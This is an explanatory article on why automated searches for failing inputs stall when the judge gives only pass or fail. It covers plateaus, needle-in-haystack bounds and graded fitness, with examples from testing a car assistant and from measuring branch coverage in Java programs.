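# Plateaus in pass/fail scoring: why searches for AI failures stall, and what graded scores and restarts can fix

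## Searching for failing inputs when the only score is pass or fail

Search-based testing uses a computer program, rather than a human tester, to look for inputs that make another system fail. That system may be a short function, the controller of a car or a chatbot. Software engineers have used these methods for decades. McMinn (2004), in *Search-based Software Test Data Generation*, credits Webb Miller and David Spooner, who published in 1976, as the first to search for a program's test inputs by running the program. More recently, researchers have applied these methods to applications built around large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

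The alternative to searching is a fixed list of test questions. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, point out two weaknesses of such lists. The model may have seen the questions in training, and no list covers all the ways people phrase a request. A search generates new tests as it runs, but it needs a signal to guide where it looks next, and often the only signal is whether the last test passed or failed.

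### One test, from request to verdict

An example from STELLAR, a testing framework from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, illustrates one turn of the test loop. A driver tells the car's assistant, "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4."

The testing program first proposes an input. It picks a few features (the kind of venue, the cuisine, the lowest acceptable rating, how polite the driver is, whether any words are missing), and a language model turns them into a sentence. The program then runs that sentence through the system under test, here the assistant, which returns a reply for the driver and a record of the place it found (Trattoria Pizzeria, Italian, rated 4.5). The judge, which is whatever decides whether an output is acceptable, passes this result. It would fail a Chinese restaurant, an Italian one rated 3.5, or a restaurant the assistant had made up. Finally,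 the program chooses the next input and repeats the process.

A judge can be a rule, a person or a language model. A simple rule can check the record, since cuisine and rating are plain data. It is harder to write a rule for whether the spoken reply helped the driver, so testers leave that question to people or to another language model. Software engineers call the judge a test oracle. *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (Fontes, Gay and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which the oracle compares the output with expectations the tester wrote beforehand and gives a binary score, pass or fail.

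This loop is a black-box search because it uses no information about the assistant's internals. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) explains that black-box methods need no internal model of the system; they only pass inputs in and observe what comes out. This lets them work on very large systems, but each test yields only an output and the judge's verdict on it.

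A search can also run only a small fraction of the possible tests. The features that Sorokin and colleagues define for the car assistant allow 11,664,000 combinations. Testing them all would take 675 days at five seconds a test, the figure they use in a similar calculation. Their runs last two or three hours and complete about 1,000 tests, which is fewer than one combination in 10,000. The results therefore depend heavily on the last step of the loop, choosing what to try next.

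### Random search, hill climbing and genetic search

Random search, the simplest method, draws each new input without regard to earlier results. Its yield depends entirely on the failure rate, the share of tested inputs that fail under a stated way of choosing them. If one in 1,000 randomly drawn requests fails, 1,000 tests will find one failure on average. In *Search Based Software Engineering*, Harman, McMinn and colleagues call random search unguided and treat it as a sanity check that a more sophisticated method should beat comfortably.

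A cleverer search needs a fitness function, the number it tries to raise or lower when choosing which inputs to keep and vary. The direction is a matter of convention. In the examples below, the search tries to lower the number, and a "better" input is one that is closer to causing a failure, even though that is worse for the driver.

Hill climbing works on one input at a time. The program picks a starting input at random and scores it. It then scores that input's neighbours, which are inputs that differ from it by one small change, such as an added "hm" or "German" in place of "Italian". If a neighbour has a better score, the program moves to it and scores the new input's neighbours. It stops when no neighbour is better. The procedure is the same whether the aim is to raise or lower the score. Some versions score every neighbour and take the best, while others take the first improvement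 they find.

Checking every neighbour takes many tests. *SHIFT* (2026), a study of test generation for ordinary programs, uses a plain hill climber as its baseline. Its input is a row of *n* whole numbers, and a neighbour is the same row with one number raised or lowered by one, so each step involves 2*n* neighbours. With a row of 13 numbers, the climber needs up to 26 tests before it moves.

Genetic search keeps a whole population of inputs, perhaps twenty requests, and replaces them round by round. Each round has these parts:

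- **Selection** picks the parents of the next round. In a common version, the tournament, the program draws a few inputs at random, keeps the one with the best score and repeats the draw until it has enough.
- **Crossover** swaps features between two parents. If one is a restaurant, Italian, rated 4, and the other a bar, German, rated 5, then swapping the cuisines gives a German restaurant rated 4 and an Italian bar rated 5.
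- **Mutation** changes features at random, so that the Italian restaurant rated 4 might become a French bakery rated 4.

The new requests go through the test loop, and the program chooses which inputs survive into the next population. It favours inputs with good scores but still gives those with poor scores a chance. Harman and colleagues explain that a population that keeps only its best members can converge too early on one part of the search space. Genetic search is also less likely than hill climbing to get stuck in one bad area, because it samples many areas at once.

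A genetic search uses the fitness function only to choose parents and survivors, since crossover and mutation do not depend on the score. The fitness function can help with those choices only if the candidates have different scores.

### Landscapes, plateaus and local optima

A fitness landscape consists of all possible inputs, their fitness values and the small changes that lead from one input to another. One can picture it as terrain, with fitness as height. For the car assistant, this terrain has one dimension per feature, so it is easier to look at a single strip of it.

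In this example, the strip is a series of requests for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4, identical except that they contain zero to six filler words ("hm", "eh"). The fitness is the rating of the restaurant the assistant returns, and a rating below 4 is a failure. The numbers are invented, on the assumption that the assistant always gives the same answer to the same request, which real language models often do not.

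| Filler words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating returned | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

A hill climber that starts at two filler words finds a rating of 4.7 at one word and 4.4 at three. It moves to three, then to four and five, and finds a failure at six. Every earlier request passes, but the climber can follow the falling ratings. A graded fitness is a fitness function with intermediate values like these, which are meant to show how close an input is to causing a failure.

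The assistant and its answers stay the same, but we now record only the verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| Filler words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At two filler words, the inputs on either side both have a fitness of 1, so the climber stops. It is on a plateau, a region in which neighbouring inputs all have the same fitness. Only a climber that starts at five filler words, next to the failure, would move towards it.

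A search can also get stuck at a local optimum, an input that scores better than all its neighbours but is not the one sought. The next example uses another imaginary assistant, again scored by rating.

| Filler words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating returned | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

At two filler words the rating is 4.1, which is lower than on either side but still a pass. A climber that always moves to the best neighbour will end up there from any start between zero and four. So a graded fitness doesn't guarantee a useful slope. Whether the ratings fall steadily before they drop below 4 depends on the assistant, and a tester who scores by rating is assuming that they do.

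The usual first remedy for both traps is to restart the search. McMinn notes that where a hill climber ends up depends heavily on where it began, so testers often restart it from somewhere else. In the last two tables, a random restart has two chances in seven of landing on the failure or right beside it, which is quite good, but those tables have only seven inputs. With nearly twelve million inputs and failures in a few small pockets, restarting may be hardly better than random search.

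### Deciding what failed and guiding the search

The first two tables describe the same assistant, the same seven requests and the same single failure, so a tester could use either one to see which requests fail. They differ in what the search can do with them, because the same verdict is often used both to decide whether an input counts as a failure and to guide the search towards the next input.

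A rule that passes 4.0 and fails 3.9 is enough for deciding whether an input passes, because deciding only requires the line between pass and fail to be in the right place. Guiding a search requires telling apart inputs on the same side of that line, which the rule can't do because it treats 4.8 and 4.1 alike. Changing the passing ratings in the first table to other numbers above 4 would not change any verdict.

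*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) makes much the same point about judges whose verdicts serve as rewards in training language models. Cole treats each verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a single cutoff. If every score moves proportionally closer to the cutoff or farther from it, without crossing it, the verdicts don't change. Training a model differs from searching for its failures, but in both cases pass/fail verdicts leave out how far each score is from the cutoff.

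A score that separates passes from failures accurately can therefore still be of little help in guiding a search. A score that puts the pass mark slightly in the wrong place may rank the passing answers well enough to guide a search usefully, provided that a more reliable check makes the final pass/fail decision.

Some fields have long separated the score that guides a search from the test that decides what counts as a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), which covers computer-controlled machines, defines falsification as finding an input that makes the system violate its specification. Its procedure has separate steps for the safety property to check and the cost function "to guide the search". Sorokin and colleagues make the same separation when they test chatbots for unsafe answers. During the search, a language model scores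 each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and afterwards a binary judge decides which answers count as failures. They chose this design because, they write, binary output alone "is insufficient during search". That reason is plausible, but they did not run the same search on the binary score to see how much worse it would do.

### The older problem: reaching every branch of a program

Software testers faced this difficulty long before chatbots existed. At each condition in a program, such as "if *a* equals *b*", execution can take one of two paths, called branches. Branch coverage is the share of branches that a set of tests reaches. Testers would like it to be 100%, because tests can't reveal a fault in a branch they never enter.

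A standard example program in the field takes three whole numbers as the sides of a triangle and reports what kind of triangle they make. One branch runs only if all three sides are equal. McMinn calculates that if each side is drawn at random between 1 and 100, the chance of reaching that branch is 1 in 10,000. If each input is scored only by whether it reaches the branch, 100 of the million possible inputs succeed and the other 999,900 all get the same score. The nearly equal sides 50, 50 and 51 score no better than 3, 90 and 41. On flat stretches like this, McMinn writes, "the search becomes random".

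Testers addressed this problem by measuring how close an input comes to satisfying a condition in the program. If the program checks whether *a* equals *b*, the measure is the difference between the two numbers, which a search can try to reduce while keeping the same goal. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) cites this measure, called the branch distance, as a well-known way to smooth the fitness landscape. *Learning How to Search* (2021) compares two fitness functions for branch coverage, the plain coverage figure and the branch distance, and describes the second as more informative and faster.

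But the remedy requires the tester to be able to open the program and read *a* and *b*. Even then, it fails if the code has already reduced the numbers to a true/false variable, or flag. The car assistant's record happens to contain a rating, which is a similar number. When a judge rules that a reply was rude, dangerous, or beside the point, there may be no such number for the tester to read.

A small change to a request in plain English can also change an AI system's answer completely or not at all, and the system may fail so often that random search works well enough on its own. Do searches stall in the same way on AI systems, and do the repairs that worked for branches still work when a judge decides whether the system passed?

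## Why search stalls on a pass/fail score

Until a search finds its first failure, every input it has tried has the same score. This follows from pass/fail scoring itself, so it is true of a chatbot as well as the triangle program. How long this lasts varies between systems, depending on how common failures are and how they are distributed among the inputs.

Suppose, as before, that the car assistant always gives the same answer to the same request. (If its answers vary, a tester can run one request many times and count the failures, and the score is then no longer strictly binary.)

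### Choosing parents by lottery

When all twenty requests in a genetic search's population pass, every tournament for a place as a parent is a tie, which the program has to break at random. If it picks twenty parents, each request has a (19/20)²⁰ chance, or about 36%, of never being picked. Around seven of the twenty therefore leave no offspring, for reasons unrelated to failing. After several rounds, the whole population descends from a handful of the original requests. Biologists call this drift. Crossover and mutation still produce new requests, but nothing steers them towards a failure.

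A hill climber can avoid stopping on the plateau by also accepting equal neighbours, but then it merely wanders.

Random search is the natural baseline for the number of tests needed to find a first failure. If the failure rate is *p*, each random test finds a failure with probability *p*. Otherwise, the tester has used one test and is back at the beginning. The average number of tests, E, therefore satisfies E = 1 + (1 − *p*)E, which gives E = 1/*p*.

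A genetic search may not depend on one lucky starting request, because its first population is a random sample of twenty. If each request fails independently with probability *p*, all twenty pass with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰.

| Failure rate | Average random tests to first failure | Chance of a failure in the first 20 | Chance of a failure in 1,000 random tests |
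|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 33 | 46% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.2% | 10% |

At a failure rate of 3%, nearly half of all searches start with at least one failure, and random search would find about 30 failures in 1,000 tests anyway. At 0.1%, 49 in 50 searches start with no failures, so all their initial tests have the same score. With a budget of about 1,000 tests, like the one Sorokin and colleagues used for the car assistant, many of those searches would also end without finding a failure.

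### One failing request among 390,625

Suppose a request has eight features with five possible values each, and exactly one of the 5⁸ = 390,625 possible requests fails. A tester who tries them in random order without repeats needs 195,313 tests on average, because the failing request is equally likely to be at any position in the order. If the tester draws at random each time without keeping track of repeats, the average rises to 390,625.

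No search method can improve on the first figure. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003) proved this in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization* for the needle-in-the-haystack problem, in which one input has a good score and all the others share the same bad one. After any number of unsuccessful tests, each untried input is equally likely to be the needle, so no rule for choosing the next one beats any other. A program can only avoid repeating inputs it has already tried. This limit applies to hill climbers, evolutionary algorithms and ant colony methods (*Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory*, 2021).

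The theorem assumes that the tester has no idea where the needle is. Someone who suspects that missing words confuse the assistant can try those requests first and, if the hunch is right, finish much sooner. But in that case the tester's knowledge shortens the search, and the score still contributes nothing.

A graded score could instead count the features in which a request differs from the failing one. This is the best case, because no real tester could compute that score without already knowing the answer. The search starts from any request and changes one feature at a time. If the score falls, the new value is right. If it rises, the old value was right. If it stays the same, both are wrong and the search tries another value. Each feature takes at most four tests, so the whole search takes at most 1 + 8 × 4 = 33 tests, and about 18 on average.

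Real scores are rarely that good, so suppose the score counts differences in only four of the eight features. The search gets those four right within 1 + 4 × 4 = 17 tests. The score can't help with the other four, so the search must go through their 5⁴ = 625 combinations blindly, which takes about 313 tests on average. Even this partial score is worth having, because it cuts the average total from 195,313 tests to about 330, nearly all of them spent on the four features it misses.

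A score can also cover every feature, but coarsely. Suppose it divides the eight features into blocks and counts the blocks that contain a mistake. Fixing a feature then improves the score only when it removes the last mistake in its block.

| Features per block | Number of blocks | Most tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 33 |
| 2 | 4 | 97 |
| 4 | 2 | 1,249 |
| 8 | 1 | 390,625 |

The last row is the pass/fail score again. Search time depends far more on the size of the blocks than on their number, because the search has no guidance within a block. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (Doerr and Kelley, 2023) reviews the same effect in "Royal Road" functions, which theorists built from such blocks. For *n* on/off features in blocks of *d*, the running time of a simple evolutionary algorithm grows in proportion to 2ᵈ × (*n*/*d*) × log(*n*/*d* + 1). Each extra feature per block roughly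 doubles the running time, while adding blocks increases it somewhat.

A two-valued score can be useful, but it guides this search poorly because passes so heavily outnumber failures. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), a survey, states that a test with *k* possible scores yields at most log₂ *k* bits of information, so a pass/fail test yields at most one. Nineteen bits are enough to single out one request among 390,625, since 2¹⁹ is 524,288. If each test could rule out half of the remaining requests, nineteen tests would do. But a test yields a full bit only when both answers are equally likely, and here a pass is almost certain, so the first test yields about 0.00005 bits on average.

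### Evolutionary algorithms on a plateau

Mathematicians have worked out how particular algorithms fare on such flat ground. In their usual model an input is a row of *n* on/off features, and one combination out of 2ⁿ is the needle. The simplest evolutionary algorithm keeps a single input. In each step it copies that input, flips each feature with some small probability *m*, and keeps the copy if its score is at least as good. Doerr and Kelley derive the exact average number of steps it needs to find the needle:

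E = Σ C(*n*, *j*) / (1 − (1 − 2*m*)ʲ), summed over *j* from 1 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* features out of *n*.

With ten features and the standard mutation rate of 1/*n*, this comes to about 1,655 steps. Raising *m* to one half makes every new input a fresh random draw, and the sum drops to 2ⁿ − 1, or 1,023. For large *n*, the standard algorithm takes about 1.58 times as long as random search, mostly because it repeats tests. At a rate of 1/*n*, mutation leaves the input unchanged about 37% of the time, and the program runs the same test again. Skipping these duplicates would only bring the algorithm level with random search.

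When there are many failures, having them close together doesn't help a search find the first one. *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (Doerr and Kelley, 2024) replaces the single needle with a cluster, where every input within *k* changes of a given one counts as a success. The search flips one feature at a time and accepts any input that scores no worse. Until it reaches the cluster, it accepts every step, so it is an unbiased random walk. When *k* is small compared with *n*, the average time approaches 2ⁿ / C(*n*, *k*), which is roughly 1/*p*, the same as for random search.

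On problems of moderate size, the walk can even be slower than random draws. With 20 features and *k* = 2, the cluster contains 211 of the 1,048,576 inputs, so random draws need about 5,000 tests. The walk needs about 7,600, according to Doerr and Kelley's exact formula. If the walk continued indefinitely, it would spend the same share of its time in the cluster as random draws do, but because it moves in small steps, its successes would come in bursts. The gaps between bursts are therefore longer, and a search that has found nothing yet is in one of those gaps.

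A search must also either accept or reject new inputs that score the same as its current one. Accepting them gives it a chance to cross the plateau, while rejecting them keeps it from wandering off. Neither rule works everywhere. *Evolutionary Algorithms* (2001), a University of Dortmund report on plateaus, presents two functions. On one, a simple algorithm finishes in a reasonable (polynomial) time if it accepts ties but takes exponential time if it rejects them. On the other, the reverse is true.

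*The Road to VEGAS* (Marmion, Dhaenens and colleagues, 2011) compared four policies for handling tied scores, using artificial landscapes with 64 on/off features and adjustable flatness. One policy never moved to an input that only tied the current score, and another always moved to the latest tied input. The other two remembered all the tied inputs found so far and chose which to explore from, one at random and the other by how well each input's neighbours had scored. With 100,000 tests per run, the two policies with a memory did significantly better on all but the simplest landscapes.

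This is encouraging for searches that meet plateaus on the way to better scores. It is less useful when the score is strictly binary, because the best of the four policies learns from differences between neighbours' scores. Around a passing input, those scores are all the same until a neighbour fails, and by then the search has already found a failure.

Most of the exact results concern algorithms that keep one input at a time. *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateau Functions* (2018) describes a method that covers many such hill climbers, but states that it is less clear how to analyse algorithms with populations. The theorem of Droste and colleagues does cover populations, because it limits every method that learns only from scores. A larger population therefore can't beat the average of 195,313 tests either.

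### Plateaus without local optima

One advantage of a binary score is that it creates no local optima short of a failure. A passing input has the worst possible score, so its neighbours either tie with it or beat it by failing.

(Definitions vary here. Marmion and colleagues call an input a local optimum whenever no neighbour is better, which would include most points on a plateau. Under that definition a binary score has plenty of local optima, but the difference between being stuck on level ground and being stuck in a hollow is still there.)

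Grading can replace the plateaus with local optima. Suppose the assistant's only fault is that it sometimes invents restaurants, which it rates 4.9. If a tester uses the rating as the fitness, the search will have a slope to follow, but the slope will lead towards requests that return real, mediocre restaurants and away from those that return invented ones.

The trap function is an extreme version of this problem. As Droste and colleagues describe it, the score is the number of features switched on, except that one secret combination scores higher than everything else. A search that follows rising scores moves toward the input with every feature on. If the secret combination has every feature off, the simple evolutionary algorithm can then reach it only by flipping all *n* features in a single step, which has a probability of 1 in *n*ⁿ. With ten features that is one in ten billion, whereas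 the algorithm took about 1,655 steps on the flat needle problem of the same size. Doerr (2020), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, notes that *n*ⁿ is also the upper limit on this algorithm's expected number of steps for any function of on/off features, so the trap is close to the worst case.

The trap function is deliberately designed to mislead a search, so it shows that replacing a flat score with a graded one carries a risk, but not how often real graded scores behave this way. On a plateau, a search does about as well as random trial, within a modest factor, while a misleading score can make it do far worse.

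### After the first failure

Once one input has failed, the scores differ and selection can favor that input. It wins every tournament that doesn't include another failing input, so the search produces many variations of it. These variations are useful only if inputs near a failure tend to fail as well.

*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) describes a program's faults by their failure rate and failure pattern, both fixed but unknown before testing. The failure pattern is the shape and location of the failing inputs, which may form a solid block, a narrow strip, or scattered points. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) reports that many independent studies found failing inputs in contiguous regions, and cites work in which blocks and strips were more common than points. This clustering helps search, but the evidence comes from programs that take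 numbers, where it is obvious which inputs are close together. For requests in English, closeness depends on which features the tester has chosen to vary.

The example with eight features shows how much clustering can help a search, even with only pass/fail results. Suppose the assistant fails whenever three particular features have particular values, say an impolite driver looking for a bakery with words missing from the sentence, whatever the other five features are. Then 5⁵ = 3,125 of the 390,625 requests fail, a rate of 0.8%, and random search needs 125 tests on average to find the first failure. If we then change one randomly chosen feature of that failing request, the new request also fails in at least five cases out of eight, because five of the features don't matter. The chance of a failure has risen from 0.8% to 62.5%.

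If the same 3,125 failures were scattered at random, a neighbour of a failing request would be no more likely to fail than any other request, and the search would return to the plateau after each success. Rare failures therefore cause the stall, and it lasts longest when they are also isolated. Common failures end it almost at once. If failures are rare but clustered, the search needs about 1/*p* attempts to find the first and very few for each of the next few dozen. These may all come from the same fault, though. A second fault in a distant part of the landscape has its own small failure rate, and a search that keeps breeding rude bakery requests is unlikely to find it.

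### When the search finds nothing

A search that ends without finding a failure may have stalled, or the system may have very few failures to find. Every test passes in both cases, so a clean record alone can't establish that failures are rare.

If *N* random tests are independent and each fails with probability *p*, they all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The largest failure rate compatible with a clean record at the usual 95% level is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is about 3/*N*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for *N* above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might think they never would.

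After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. For the car assistant, which has 11,664,000 feature combinations, this means that up to about 35,000 requests could still fail. The bound also applies only to requests drawn the way the tester drew them. If real drivers favour the combinations that fail, they will meet failures more often than the tester would.

A stalled genetic search doesn't justify even the 0.3% upper bound on the failure rate, because its 1,000 tests are not independent. Most are variations on a few ancestors, so they cover a much narrower range of requests than 1,000 unrelated tests would. The tester can safely treat only the first population as a random sample. If that population consists of twenty requests, the upper bound is about 14%.

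A related problem arises in greybox fuzzing, a method that runs a program on many generated inputs and creates new inputs from the ones that reach new code. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* examines the residual risk of such a campaign, which is the chance that the next input will reveal an error when none has so far. Statistical estimates designed for independent tests substantially underestimate this risk, because the chance of hitting a given error rises as the search adapts. An engineer who trusted them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. A stalled pass/fail search has no working signal to adapt to, but it calls for the same caution about formulas that assume independent tests. A tester who wants to use the 3/*N* bound can set aside part of the budget for independent random tests and count only those.

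## Plateaus in branch coverage and how they were measured

The calculations so far have used invented landscapes. Only measurement can show whether real systems produce such plateaus and how large they are. Ordinary programs are the easiest to measure, because a researcher can look inside them, record how close each test came to a given branch, and see how often that number changes.

### From a comparison to a distance

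Suppose a program runs a piece of code only if a whole number *x* equals 42. The branch distance for this condition is |*x* − 42|. When *x* is 0 the distance is 42, when *x* is 40 it is 2, and when the condition holds it is 0. Bogdan Korel introduced this measure in 1990 for comparisons between numbers. According to *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, later researchers extended it to conditions joined by AND and OR, and to text comparisons.

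A standard Java integer has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the score showed only whether *x* was 42, a search would face the needle problem and need more than two billion tests on average. With the branch distance, every step towards 42 lowers the score, whatever the starting point, so there are no local optima on the way.

Distances from different conditions are on different scales, so testing tools normalise each one to the range from 0 to 1. A common formula is *d*/(*d* + 1), which keeps smaller distances smaller, turning 42 into 0.977 and 2 into 0.667.

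Many conditions sit inside other conditions, and an input that never gets as far as the comparison with 42 has no value of |*x* − 42| to report. The approach level covers this case. It counts how many further conditions stood between the target and the point where the input left the path to it. Albunian, Fraser and Sudholt (2020), in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in Unit Test Generation*, give the usual fitness function for a single branch:

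fitness = approach level + normalised branch distance

The distance here is measured at the condition where the input left the path to the target code. For example, a program might check in order whether *a* is greater than 10, *b* equals *c*, and *x* equals 42, and run the target code only if all three hold.

| Input | Leaves the path at | Approach level | Branch distance | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
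| *a* = 5 | *a* > 10 | 2 | 6 | 2.857 |
| *a* = 12, *b* = 3, *c* = 8 | *b* == *c* | 1 | 5 | 1.833 |
| *a* = 12, *b* = 8, *c* = 8, *x* = 0 | *x* == 42 | 0 | 42 | 0.977 |
| *a* = 12, *b* = 8, *c* = 8, *x* = 40 | *x* == 42 | 0 | 2 | 0.667 |
| *a* = 12, *b* = 8, *c* = 8, *x* = 42 | nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The normalised distance is always below 1, so an input that gets one condition further scores better than any input that doesn't, however large its remaining distance is. The third input therefore scores better than the second, although its raw distance is more than eight times as large.

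### The flag problem

Suppose the programmer makes the comparison early, stores the result in a true/false variable called `isAnswer`, and later writes `if (isAnswer)`. The program behaves as before, but *x* no longer appears in the condition that guards the target. The condition tests only this flag, which Java's compiled code stores as 1 or 0, so the distance can take only two values.

| *x* | 0 | 20 | 40 | 41 | 42 | 43 |
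|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance for `x == 42` | 42 | 22 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance for `isAnswer` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The score no longer improves as the input gets closer to 42, so the search can again find 42 only by chance. The approach level still guides the search, but only as far as the check on the flag.

Flags are common in ordinary code. Methods such as `isValid` and `hasNext` return them, and programmers consider it good style to hide the details behind such names. But the numbers used to compute a flag still exist a few lines earlier, and a testability transformation, which rewrites the program to make tests easier to find, can sometimes recover them.

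Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues (2018), in *Random or Evolutionary Search for Object-Oriented Test Suite Generation?*, looked at how much this matters in practice. They randomly selected 1,000 Java classes from 110 open-source projects. (A class is a unit of code that bundles data with the methods that work on it.) They generated tests for each class with EvoSuite, a widely used research tool, and compared random search with two population methods, a genetic algorithm and one modelled on chemical reactions. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

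As expected, the evolutionary methods covered more of the branches that had a slope than random search did. But the vast majority of branches had none, and the overall advantage was smaller than the researchers had predicted. They concluded that random search may be enough to reach high coverage of most classes.

A flat branch can still be easy to cover. If half of all inputs make a flag true, a search can easily find one by chance. EvoSuite can also cover some branches that very few inputs reach, because it collects the constants in a program's code and tries them as inputs. If 42 appears in the code, EvoSuite may well try it early, whether or not the branch tests a flag.

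### Measuring flatness with random walks

Researchers can't score every input to find out how flat a landscape is, so they usually take a random walk through it. They start from a random test, change it slightly, score the result, and continue from the new test whether or not the score improved. The sequence of scores indicates the landscape's shape. Researchers have since used such methods on landscapes of text prompts.

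Albunian and colleagues did this for Java classes. They began with 346 classes that an earlier study had chosen for their complexity, with between 2 and 7,939 branches each. Eight depended on an environment that EvoSuite couldn't supply, and seven more ran out of time, which left 331. A test for a class is a short sequence of statements that create objects and call methods. Its neighbours are the tests that EvoSuite's mutation can produce from it by deleting, editing or inserting statements. They ran 30 walks of 1,000 steps for each class and scored every branch separately at each step, so each branch has, in effect, its own landscape over the same set of tests.

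Separately, they ran a genetic search, the Many-Objective Sorting Algorithm (MOSA), 30 times on each class, with a limit of one minute per run. MOSA treats each uncovered branch as a separate goal. A branch's success rate is the share of these runs that covered it. The researchers compared the success rates with the walks to see which features of the terrain were associated with success.

They used six measures. Autocorrelation measures how closely each score resembles the score a fixed number of steps later. It is near 1 when scores change gradually and near 0 when they change erratically. Neutrality distance is the number of steps in the walk before the score first changes. Neutrality volume is the number of areas of equal score the walk passes through. A walk with scores 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 has three such areas, while 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 has five and is therefore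 less flat.

The other three measures record only the direction of each change, not its size. The first of those two walks becomes level, level, down, level, up, level. Information content measures the variety of places where one kind of move is followed by a different kind. Partial information content is the share of moves left after removing the level moves and the repeated ones, which is two out of six for the first walk and three out of six for the second. Density-basin information is based on the places where two moves in a row are the same. If a walk's score never changes, its information content and partial information content are both zero.

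The landscapes were mostly plateau by nearly all these measures. On average, the score did not change during the first 20% of a walk. Information content, which ranges from 0 to 1, was around 0.1 for many branches, and partial information content was below 0.04 for most.

To see what separates easy branches from hard ones, Albunian and colleagues sorted the branches by whether the search covered them in more than half of its runs and whether the random walks did.

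| Branches covered by | Steps before the score first changed | Information content | Calls that ended in an exception | Branches in private methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (easy) | 114 | 0.401 | 8% | 6% |
| Search only | 129 | 0.125 | 28% | 14% |
| Neither (hard) | 516 | 0.076 | 42% | 46% |
| Random walk only | 258 | 0.098 | 0% | 0% |

For hard branches, the average walk spent more than half its steps on the plateau where it began. This average understates the difference, because a walk that never left its plateau is recorded as 1,000 steps even if the plateau extends further.

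The few branches in the last row are an oddity. All of them depended on true/false conditions, probably checks for whether an object is in some unusual state. A random walk makes many calls on the same object and sometimes produces that state by accident. The search prefers shorter tests when scores are equal, so it tends to discard the extra calls that would have helped. Scores on a plateau are usually equal, so even a harmless-looking tie-break like this one can end up steering the search.

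### Why rugged landscapes were easier

Textbooks treat ruggedness as a difficulty, since a jagged landscape has many local optima to get stuck in. For these Java classes the relationship ran the other way. Information content had the strongest correlation with the success rate, at 0.488, and partial information content was close behind at 0.476. Neutrality distance had a correlation of −0.34, meaning that branches with longer plateaus at the start tended to be covered less often. (These are rank correlations. A value of 1 would mean that the measure and the success rate put the branches in the same order, and −1 that they put them in opposite orders.)

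One reason is that the alternative to a rugged landscape was a flat one. Where most steps change nothing, any change in the score can help guide the search, even if some changes mislead it. The branches covered by the search but missed by the random walk fit this explanation, because they produced many distinct scores, as one would expect from a slope.

The easy branches had the most rugged landscapes but very few distinct scores. Albunian and colleagues suspect that this ruggedness comes from conditions that flip constantly, such as a check on whether a value is missing. If random changes keep flipping a condition, random search will satisfy it anyway, so in these cases the ruggedness results from an easy target and gives the search no particular help.

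The result also depends on the degree of ruggedness. An average information content of 0.4 is moderate, and the researchers limit their conclusion to the ruggedness they observed. The finding doesn't imply that a tester should welcome a graded score that varies at random.

Autocorrelation, the most familiar of the six measures, was almost useless here, with a correlation of 0.04. That makes sense because autocorrelation is high both on a long, gentle slope and on a plateau with a single cliff. For example, a walk that scores 1 for 500 steps and 0 for the next 500 has an autocorrelation of 0.997 between neighbouring steps, and a tester who saw only that figure might well think the landscape ideal for hill climbing.

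### Private methods, exceptions and flags

Albunian and colleagues traced the plateaus to three features of the code.

Only code in the same class can call a private method, so a test can reach one only by calling a public method that uses it. The fitness function measures progress inside a method, but not progress toward getting the method called. Until a test causes the private method to be called, every test gets the same score for every branch inside it.

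An exception is an error that stops a method partway through. Many methods throw one immediately without a properly prepared object, such as an order with a customer and at least one item. The test then stops before it reaches the branch condition, so there is no distance to guide the search. As the table shows, 42% of calls to methods with hard branches ended in an exception, compared with 8% for methods with easy branches.

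Flags are the third cause. To find them, the researchers sorted branches by the instruction that Java's compiler had produced. Comparisons with zero, which is mostly how true/false conditions appear in compiled code, were the largest category among easy and hard branches alike. The researchers regard comparisons between two whole numbers as the only category that can provide a slope, and these made up only about a quarter of the branches in each of the three main groups. (The sorting is a little rough, because the compiler uses the same instructions for `if (isAnswer)` and for a genuine numerical test such as `if (x > 0)`.)

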